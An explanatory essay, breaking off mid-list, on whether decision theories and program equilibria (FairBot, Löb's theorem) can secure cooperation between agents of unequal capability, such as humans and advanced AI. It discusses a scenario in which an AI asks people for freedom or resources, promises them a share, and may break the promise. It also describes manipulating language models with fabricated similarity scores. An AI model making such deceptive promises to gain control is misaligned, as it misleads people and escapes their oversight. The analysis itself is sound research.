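# Can Decision Theory Secure Cooperation Between Agents of Very Different Capability?

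## The prisoner's dilemma, decision theories and kinds of capability

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among possible acts, given what it believes and wants. Game theory covers cases where the result also depends on what other agents choose. Both fields apply to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither acted selfishly than if both did. The standard conclusion is that rational players who meet only once will not cooperate.

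A minority has long disputed this. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the dissent to Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. Later writers argued that players might also have reason to cooperate if one can predict the other, or if each can read the program that the other runs. The simplest of these arguments pair a player with an equal, often an exact copy of itself. It is a further question whether they still work when one player is far more capable than the other, as an advanced AI might be compared with humans.

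Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the game in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any payoffs will do so long as a lone defector gets the most, then come mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a lone cooperator gets the least. A common choice of numbers is this one, with A's payoff first in each cell:

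| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for A in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting.

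A player needs to know only its own payoffs to apply the dominance argument, not the other player's intelligence or preferences. Greater intelligence alone therefore doesn't prevent defection, since any player who accepts the argument will defect. The stakes don't have to be equal either, because the argument doesn't involve comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. But both players must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so a player strong enough to do just as well from open conflict as from cooperation is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

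The game is also played only once. In a repeated game, players can reward or punish each other for earlier choices, which makes cooperation much easier to explain. In a one-shot game they can't, so any remaining reason to cooperate has to come from some connection between the two choices themselves.

### Newcomb's problem and three ways to choose

Philosophers usually study such connections through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a typical version. An agent stands before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. She has since left. Should the agent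 take both boxes or only the opaque one?

David Lewis showed in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In the table above, B's cooperation adds 2 to A's payoff whatever A does, and A's defection adds 1 whatever B does. B's cooperation is therefore like putting 2 in Newcomb's large box, and A's defection is like taking the small box, which contains 1, as well. If B's choice tends to match A's, A is in the same position as Newcomb's agent. Three decision theories give different accounts of what A should do.

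An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best causal effects. In Newcomb's problem, nothing the agent does now can change what the opaque box holds. If p is the probability that it holds the million, taking one box is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, run the same calculation for a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. So the CDT agent defects, the copy does too, and each gets 1. Defenders of CDT know that their agents end up with less money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they usually reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. They can also grant that a rational person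 would, before the prediction, cultivate a disposition to take one box, while holding that taking one box is still irrational.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it is evidence for, rather than by its effects, and recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, learning that one had taken only the opaque box would be worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, on average, while learning that one had taken both would be worth about $11,000. EDT favors taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Against an exact copy, the EDT agent compares 2 for matching cooperation with 1 for matching defection, and cooperates. If the other player matches its choice only with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting 3 − 2q, so it cooperates when q is above three quarters. The standard objection is that EDT agents treat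 every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose that smoking does no harm, but that a certain lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the usual reading, an EDT agent gives up smoking to avoid the bad news, although abstaining does not reduce its risk of cancer. Some defenders have refined the theory so that the agent smokes, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the refined agent also takes both of Newcomb's boxes.

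Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories that includes Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). An LDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but both will show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. A good predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure, so the agent reasons that if its procedure outputs "take one box", the predictor will have foreseen this. It therefore takes one box and leaves the $1,000. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself for the same reason. In the smoking lesion problem it smokes, because the lesion doesn't contain a model of the agent's reasoning.

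LDT requires an agent to work out what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not in fact give. Nobody has a satisfactory general method for answering such questions, known as logical counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. Philosophers also dispute the standard by which LDT agents are judged to do better. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* traces the intuition behind the theory to the idea that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent who has it. A causal theorist can accept that one-boxers get rich and still deny that the money a choice earns measures how rational it is.

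EDT and LDT share a feature that matters more for the question of unequal agents than their disagreement does. The cooperating agent in these examples is selfish: it places no value on what its copy receives and cooperates only because the copy's choice is linked to its own. If the other player would cooperate with the same probability p whatever the agent did, the agent would expect 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so followers of all three theories would defect.

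One agent's choice depends on another's if it would have been different had the other's been different. This dependence need not run both ways. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is far better at prediction than the agent, who may have no idea what she did. This doesn't matter, because only her act has to depend on the agent's. But for two selfish players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, each has to find that the other's choice depends on its own. Dependence runs both ways between exact copies, but it may run only one way between players who differ in speed or in how easily they can be read.

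### Five kinds of capability

"More capable" covers at least five different abilities, and an agent can lead in some while trailing in others.

Newcomb's problem brings out one kind of capability, the ability to predict the other agent, which need not match general intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict its choice with 90% accuracy. The programmers may be stronger than the AI at prediction. If they cooperate exactly when they expect the AI to, its expected payoff is 1.8 if it cooperates and 1.2 if it defects, however far it surpasses them at everything else.

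Computing time is a separate kind of capability, because an agent may hold a complete copy of another's program and still lack the time to work out what that program will do. This limit most affects agents that look for a mathematical proof of how the other will behave. Such an agent has a proof budget, the maximum length of proof it can search through before acting. If the shortest proof that the other will cooperate is longer than the budget, the agent is no better off than if no proof existed.

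Some gaps would remain even with unlimited time, because they come from the axioms an agent reasons from. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, an agent uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, to reason about a program that always defects. The agent can easily prove that the program defects, but it cannot prove that Peano arithmetic contains no proof that the program cooperates. That would amount to proving that Peano arithmetic is free of contradiction, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms, if they are consistent, cannot establish this about themselves. With the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the proof is short. A slow agent with this axiom can therefore reach a conclusion that the fastest agent without it never will. This difference matters when agents reason about what other agents can prove.

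A case from Derek Parfit illustrates the power to bind oneself. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT would see nothing to gain by paying. They know this in advance, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and they stay in the desert. A signed and enforceable contract would save them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent needs no contract, because it acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, and so it pays. But it survives only because the driver can tell that it will pay. The ability to bind oneself therefore requires both fixing one's future conduct and being legible, that is, built so that another agent can verify how one will behave.

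Material power is the ability to take what one wants, or to make others suffer for refusing it. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for humans and wants zinc that humans own. The AI does best if it steals the zinc and nobody retaliates, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and is punished. Whether it trades depends on whether people can credibly threaten to punish it, not on either side's skill at logic.

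Material power also differs from the other four kinds of capability because it changes the payoffs, while prediction, computing time, axioms and self-binding affect whether the two agents' choices depend on each other. If the stronger agent got 2.5 from mutual defection instead of 1, it would have no reason to cooperate even if the two choices always matched, because mutual cooperation would bring it only 2. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes the same distinction in a model of bargaining between humans and AI. The model separates what each side would have if talks failed from what Mohseni calls bargaining power, which depends on patience, commitment and speed of action.

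### When cooperation counts as reliable

Two players who each toss a coin to decide whether to cooperate will both cooperate a quarter of the time, but this doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is worth relying on only if it passes four tests, and some well-known examples pass only two or three.

Cooperation must arise from how the agents choose and what they know about each other, not from luck, and neither agent may be exploited. Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. An unconditional cooperator is exploitable. When it meets a defector, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. The table allows only one way of cooperating, whereas real agreements can divide the gains in many ways, so an agent that is unexploitable in the technical sense can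 still get a very bad deal. Mohseni points out that an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both parties and still leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met.

Agents with different designs must also be able to cooperate. A program could read its opponent's code and cooperate only if that code is identical to its own. Two such programs reliably cooperate, and neither can be exploited. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding one irrelevant comment to one program's code makes the other defect. Barasz and colleagues use "robust" only for cooperation that does not require the two programs to be identical.

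Finally, cooperation must survive a gap in capability. It helps to consider the five kinds of capability separately, because an arrangement might tolerate unequal computing time but fail under unequal material power. Cooperation between exact copies, the strongest example for EDT and LDT, does well on the tests of luck and exploitation. It can't show whether cooperation would pass the other two tests, because copies by definition have the same design and the same abilities.

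The practical case that worries people differs from the exact copy in almost every respect. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that current training methods produce AI whose reasoning even its engineers often cannot understand, except by reading the text it writes while working through a problem. Investigators of a July 2026 hack of the company Hugging Face relied on such text from the AI agents involved. Newer models increasingly reason without writing anything down. Humans have no code or proof to offer, but a sufficiently capable AI might predict them rather well.

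Opinions differ on what to expect from such a pairing. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a very capable system is unlikely to cooperate if its designers built it to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. Thompson thinks ordinary incentives could restrain even an AI indifferent to human welfare. Some people hope that decision theory itself will lead such an AI to cooperate, but *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* calls this hope a misunderstanding of LDT.

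The hope is easiest to examine by recasting Parfit's bargain with the AI as the passenger and people as the driver. The AI asks people for something it needs now, perhaps freedom to act or control of some resource, and promises them a share of what it later gains. Unlike Parfit's driver, people are not good at detecting lies, and once they have handed over what the AI needs, they may have no way to make it keep its promise. Would an AI that reasons well and cares only about its own goals have any reason to keep it? If so, how could people distinguish that AI from one that had no such reason?

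## Cooperation between agents that reason alike

In *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983) could not accept that a rational player must always defect in a one-shot game. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as a single move against all nineteen others. *Scientific American* funded the payoffs. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the other player got nothing. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter told them to get as much money as possible for themselves and did not allow them to consult one another.

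Hofstadter hoped that they would all cooperate, on the strength of this argument:

1. The players are all rational, decide by reasoning alone, and know this about one another.
2. They all face the same problem.
3. A valid argument is valid for everyone, so if reasoning settles the problem, it gives every player the same answer.
4. Either all of them will cooperate, then, or all of them will defect.
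5. Each player prefers $57 to $19, so each should cooperate.

Hofstadter calls this kind of cooperation superrationality. Superrational players take into account that the others are superrational too, and that the others know the same about them.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to the argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision and defected, because he thought nothing he did would affect anyone else's choice. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's view. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected because he calculated that he would make about three times as much by defecting against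 such a group. He had used his own inclinations as evidence of what the others would do, but he treated their choices as fixed when making his own.

A causal theorist can accept the first four steps but disputes the fifth. If the dominance argument is sound, every rational player will find it and defect. Hofstadter defends the fifth step by imagining that the other players' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. If the question were what 507 divided by 13 is, a player who corrected an answer of 49 to 39 would then expect the envelopes to contain 39s, without thinking that the correction had changed the other players' answers. In the same way, a player who switches from D to C should then expect the envelopes to contain Cs.

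This analogy is better evidence that the players will all give the same answer than that the answer will be C. The schoolchild's answer is 39 even if the child would like it to be 49, but the players are supposed to choose C because they would like everyone to choose it. That requires an extra principle, which the causal theorist rejects, that a reasoner should choose the answer they would most like all similar reasoners to give.

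Soares and Fallenstein's case against CDT, which involves two identical deterministic programs, does not depend on the claim that reason leads everyone to the same conclusion. The programs will act alike because they have the same code and the same inputs, even if both reason badly. Two of the four outcomes in the payoff table therefore cannot occur. The causal theorist still treats the copy's act as fixed, and defects. Soares and Fallenstein grant that this reasoning is right for a programmer who can alter one of the programs after the copying, and who should therefore make it defect. A programmer who writes the code before the copying should make it cooperate, since the change will appear in both programs. CDT treats a deliberating agent as if it were in the first programmer's position, while EDT and LDT in effect treat it as if it were in the second's.

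### How much likeness is enough

Exact copies are rare, so it matters how far the argument stretches. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating alone. Suppose the other player matches the agent's choice with probability q, whichever choice that is. By EDT's reckoning, cooperating is worth qR + (1 − q)S and defecting is worth qP + (1 − q)T. Cooperating is better when q(R − P) is greater than (1 − q)(T − S), which means when

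q > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

The threshold is 3/4 with the standard payoffs, as before, and 5/7 (about 71%) with Hofstadter's. It is always above one half, because T − S is always larger than R − P in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can be very close to one half. In an example from *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), Alice and Sue have each arranged for $1 million to go to the other, but each can still change the payment to $1,000 for herself. In this case, q only has to exceed 50.05%.

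A high q can be misleading, however. An agent that nearly always cooperates will nearly always match an unconditional cooperator, even though their choices are unconnected. The agent needs to compare the other's chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates, x, with that chance if the agent defects, y. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 2x and defecting is worth 1 + 2y, so cooperating is better only if x − y is more than one half. Against the unconditional cooperator, x and y are both 1, so the difference is zero. For Alice and Sue, a difference of just over one in a thousand is enough, so a very weak connection can justify cooperation if the other's cooperation is valuable and the temptation to defect is small.

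*What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* considers a case in which Alice is unsure whether Bob's choice is tied to hers, so that they will match, or independent of it. With the standard payoffs, she should cooperate if she gives the tie a probability above one half, whatever an independent Bob would do. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the threshold depends on what an independent Bob would do, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. The threshold rises from one third if he would certainly defect to one half if he would certainly cooperate.

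Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI whose programmers predict its choice with 90% accuracy. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, the AI passes these tests easily, with an expected payoff of 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. But Soares and Fallenstein specify only the accuracy, not how the programmers act on their prediction. If the programmers defect whatever they predict, the AI gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, however accurate the predictions are.

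Selfish programmers would also be tempted to defect once they have predicted cooperation, because defecting will probably bring them 3 instead of 2. They have a reason to stick to the rule only if the AI can tell whether they will. If it can tell that they will, it cooperates, and they get 2.1 on average. They get 2 when they predict correctly and 3 in the one case in ten when they wrongly predict defection and defect. If the AI can tell that they will defect regardless, it defects too, and they get 1.

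A 90% match between near copies leads to the same calculation as a 90% match between a predictor and its subject. But the first match comes from similarity, which is necessarily mutual, while the second comes from prediction, which may go only one way.

### A human and a superior mind

A person could decide on superrational grounds to cooperate with a much more capable AI. Would the AI have chosen differently if the person had reasoned differently?

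According to *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, the choices of two agents depend on each other only if the agents have compatible decision theories, form beliefs in similar ways and have compatible evidence. Suppose somebody tells a CDT agent and an EDT agent that their choices are certain to match. The EDT agent cooperates but the CDT agent defects anyway, so their choices don't match. A person and an AI could fail to meet all three conditions, and they would almost certainly fail to meet the one about evidence, since the AI would know a great deal that the person doesn't.

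One reader of the essay objected that only beliefs should matter. If Alice and Bob use the same decision algorithm, and each believes that the other shares their algorithm and beliefs, they should cooperate, however they came by those beliefs. The essay's author replied that Alice might believe all this about an unconditional cooperator. She would then cooperate and get 2, when she could have defected and got 3. The objection seems right about what Alice should do given her beliefs. But her payoff depends on whether those beliefs are true, and two agents' choices don't depend on each other just because the agents believe they do. If a person cooperates because they wrongly believe that an AI shares their algorithm and beliefs, and the AI defects, the person gets 0.

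*Notes on can you control the past* distinguishes an agent from its decision procedure, which gives a better case for a link between very different minds. A predictor may have no idea what someone will draw on a blank sheet, since that could depend on any passing thought, and still easily foresee whether that person will take one box. This is possible if the person reduces the problem to a simple, abstract one and lets nothing else affect the choice. A pocket calculator and a supercomputer get the same answer to 507 ÷ 13, so a difference in power alone doesn't rule out agreement, and perhaps a human and an AI could agree on a sufficiently simple decision problem.

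But the AI would have to be solving only that simple problem. It would need a reason to ignore everything else it knows that bears on the choice, including what it knows about the human, and the more capable it is, the more it would have to ignore. The human and the AI may also face different problems. If people are deciding whether to hand over a resource, and the AI is deciding whether to share what it later makes from it, there is no single answer that both could give.

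Superrational players can follow the same policy without all taking the same action, provided that their positions are interchangeable. Hofstadter imagines twenty people who can each claim a billion-dollar prize, which a player wins only if nobody else claims it. Each should roll a twenty-sided die and claim the prize only if one particular face comes up, which gives each player a chance of winning of just under 2%. It is much less clear what policy a human and an AI would share if they had different options, information and goals. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, which discusses cooperation with distant agents, DiGiovanni (2025) suggests that agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values. This is discouraging for cooperation between humans and an AI if the AI doesn't care what humans want.

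When two agents don't reason alike, prediction could still link their choices, but perhaps only in one direction. Suppose the AI can work out what the person will do, but the person has no insight into the AI. If the AI were sure to copy the person's choice, the person should cooperate and get 2 rather than 1. But a selfish AI does better by defecting whichever choice it foresees, so it has no reason to copy the person, and the person should defect as well. This differs from Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the predictor rewards people who take one box.

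Even exact copies can lose their connection in this way. Suppose one twin opens the other's envelope before choosing and finds a C. The twins no longer have the same inputs, and the one who looked can't learn anything more about the envelope from its own choice. Under EDT it should now defect, because that gets it 3 instead of 2. Under CDT it should have defected even without looking.

An updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best before certain information arrived, might still cooperate after seeing the other player cooperate. Whether it does depends on how well the first mover could predict its policy. Suppose the first mover can tell with accuracy r whether the agent will return cooperation or exploit it, and cooperates only if it expects cooperation in return. The agent answers defection with defection under either policy. A policy of returning cooperation then has an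 expected payoff of 2r + (1 − r), and a policy of exploiting it has an expected payoff of 3(1 − r) + r, so returning it is better only if r is above two thirds. If the first mover can only guess, r is one half, and the expected payoff is 2 for exploiting cooperation and 1.5 for returning it. An updateless AI that can compute a human's choice would therefore have a selfish reason to return cooperation only if the human can predict fairly well what the AI will do.

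### Agents that see only how similar they are

A rough indication of the other agent's policy may be enough for cooperation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies agents that observe a single number, a possibly noisy measure of how differently their two policies handle the present decision. Two principals each submit a policy, which uses the number to choose an act. This arrangement avoids the dispute between decision theories because the policy one principal submits causally affects the number the other's policy receives. A principal who follows CDT can therefore have a good reason to submit a policy that cooperates with similar policies.

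In the simplest example, each policy cooperates if a measured difference is no higher than its threshold. The measured difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one principal lowers its threshold by a small amount d, the measured difference also rises by d, so its policy defects with probability 2d and the other policy defects with probability d. With the standard payoffs, the first principal gains 2d from its own defections and loses 2d from the other's, so it breaks even. If the payoff is 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for lone defection, it loses d overall. Neither principal can gain by making its policy less cooperative, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

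Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an outcome gives each player at least as much as it could secure against an opponent bent on hurting it, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. In the proof, each player's policy is to play its part in the outcome if the measure is 0 and punish the other player if it is 1. These outcomes include lopsided deals. In the standard game, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperated only two thirds of the time, for payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3 respectively. Whoever designs the measure therefore has a good deal of influence over who gets what.

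A second theorem rules out such deals under stricter conditions. The game must be symmetric, and each player's action must add a fixed amount to each payoff regardless of what the other does. The measure must treat the players alike, assign the smallest difference to copies, and give little information when the difference is large. The best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff. The proof works because a principal who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. A much weaker agent may be unable to do this, because it lacks the means to run the stronger agent's policy or has different options to choose from. In that case, the theorem does not rule out a bad deal for the weaker agent.

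The experiments used neural networks in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation was worth −1 to each player and full defection −5. Networks that took turns learning the best response to each other nearly always ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. Oesterheld and colleagues then trained each network beforehand to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents. With this preliminary training, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs were usually very close. The networks cooperated almost fully by the end of the preliminary training but partly unlearned cooperation when they played each other. Both players in each run were trained the same way, so the experiments didn't test how a weak learner would fare against a strong one.

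Agents might also judge similarity for themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that model themselves as part of the world they are predicting, and so can use their own plans as evidence of what similar agents will do. Such agents can have a reason to cooperate with a twin, but they risk seeing a similarity that isn't there.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that current language models tend to cooperate with players they are told are similar to them. The researchers gave each of nine models a score from 0 to 100% for its similarity to the other player, then had it play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of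 80%, then went back to defecting at higher scores. As the superrational argument would suggest, the models' written reasoning mostly cited their own payoffs and seldom the common good.

Kundu and colleagues also mention an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models had attitudes more favorable to EDT. If that trend continues, a very capable AI may well find superrational arguments persuasive. But it could accept them and still defect against humans because it thinks their choices don't depend on its own.

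The models were much worse at judging whether a score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. The models also overestimated how similar they were to one another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, their answers differed so much that scores based on agreement led to almost constant defection. When the models read each other's answers and explanations and estimated the similarity themselves, they gave high scores and cooperated much more. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate such agents. A stronger agent that intended to defect could get a weaker one to cooperate just by persuading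 it that the two of them think alike.

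## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

Two agents that can read each other's code don't have to guess whether they think alike or take anyone's word for it. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two programmers who each submit a program to play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program can read the other's text before choosing, and the programmers receive the payoffs. The setting relies on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

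A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither programmer could get more by submitting a different program while the other program stayed the same. In the simplest cooperative example, both submit the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Each programmer gets 2, and a programmer who submitted any other program would face defection and get at most 1. As with policies that respond to similarity, even a follower of CDT therefore has a reason to submit a cooperative program.

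Tennenholtz also proves a more general theorem, which is less comforting for a weak player. In any finite game, program equilibria can support the same kind of lopsided deals as measures of similarity, as long as each player gets at least the payoff that the others could hold it down to. The players all submit the same program, which specifies each player's part in the deal and punishes anyone who submits a different one. Whoever writes the shared program can therefore choose the split, within that limit.

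The copy-matching program is fragile as well, since changing even a comment ends cooperation. Before Tennenholtz, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had each described the same idea in the 1980s, Howard in the programming language BASIC and McAfee as a formula in the mathematical theory of computation. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard's and McAfee's programs would have defected against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to anticipate what other programmers will write. Agents of very different capability will hardly ever have the same code, so under this rule they would hardly ever cooperate.

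A program might instead run its opponent to see what it does. If the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever reaches a decision, unless the programs have some way to stop the simulations, such as occasionally cooperating at random. Barasz and colleagues had their agents look for proofs instead.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

The program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot looks for a proof, from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it, however clever. No program can get 3 against FairBot, and the only way to get 2 is to cooperate.

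Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, but this is hard to see from their code. Each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After a few minutes' discussion, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

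The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let PA stand for Peano arithmetic, let PA ⊢ φ mean that PA proves the statement φ, and let □φ be the statement, written in the language of arithmetic, that a proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem is:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if Peano arithmetic can prove that φ is true if it is provable, then it can prove φ. So it can prove "if φ is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because the axioms seem like they should guarantee it for every φ. Suppose φ is "0 = 1". Proving that φ is true if it is provable then amounts to proving that φ isn't provable, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that 0 = 1. So if it is consistent, it can't prove that it is, which is Gödel's second incompleteness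 theorem.

For the two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof then has five steps:

1. From the definition of FairBot, PA proves that □A → B and that □B → A.
2. PA therefore proves that (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If both statements are provable, both are true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" also has a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA proves that □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
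4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both FairBots can therefore find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate. The argument never assumes that their texts are alike.

The last step relies on Löb's theorem, which can be proved as follows. Write C for "both programs cooperate", and assume that PA proves □C → C. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then C". Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then PA can also prove that Ψ is provable, and from these two facts it can prove C. By the assumption, C is therefore true. This shows that if Ψ is provable, then C, which is just what Ψ states. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves Ψ, and C follows. The people who guessed that the programs would defect mostly pictured an endless chain, in which each program has to prove that the other proves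 that it proves something, but the self-referring sentence Ψ makes this chain unnecessary.

The same trick does not produce mutual defection. FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent will cooperate, so to prove that a FairBot will defect, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that some statement has no proof. It can never do this, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that one is unprovable would also prove Peano arithmetic's own consistency.

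The outcome therefore depends on what each program does by default. Critch and colleagues also consider a program called CUPOD, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect and cooperates otherwise. Two CUPODs with large enough proof budgets defect against each other, because Löb's theorem guarantees that they find a proof that both will defect. This happens even though CUPOD sounds kinder than FairBot, since it never defects against a program that cooperates.

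CUPOD does even worse against FairBot. Critch and colleagues suspected this but couldn't prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it for programs with equal proof budgets in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their formal system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof produces another proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into CUPOD, so the two must make opposite choices against each other. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it must defect while CUPOD cooperates, which gives FairBot 3 and CUPOD 0. The two programs have the same axioms, proof budget and access to code. They differ only in that CUPOD cooperates when it can't prove how the other will act, while FairBot defects.

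### How far FairBot's cooperation reaches

FairBot cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and with many programs built on different ideas. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares the copy-matching program with four others: FairBot; a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's; a program that sometimes cooperates at random and otherwise copies what its opponent does; and a version of PrudentBot, a more selective variant of FairBot. With suitable settings, any two of these four cooperate, and neither programmer could do better by submitting a different program. The copy-matching program cooperates with none of them. So programmers who had never coordinated and disagreed about the best approach could still write programs that cooperate.

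Two FairBots can cooperate even if they have different axioms, as long as they share a common core in which Löb's theorem holds. Barasz and colleagues mention an extreme case in which two FairBots cooperate although one assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other assumes that it isn't. The second FairBot, however, can be exploited. Suppose it meets an agent that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction. That agent will defect, but the second FairBot can prove from its false axiom that the agent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0.

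### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, since it's easy to prove that such an opponent will cooperate. It gets 2 when it could have got 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect, and they designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds both of the following:

- a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot;
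- a proof, from Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector.

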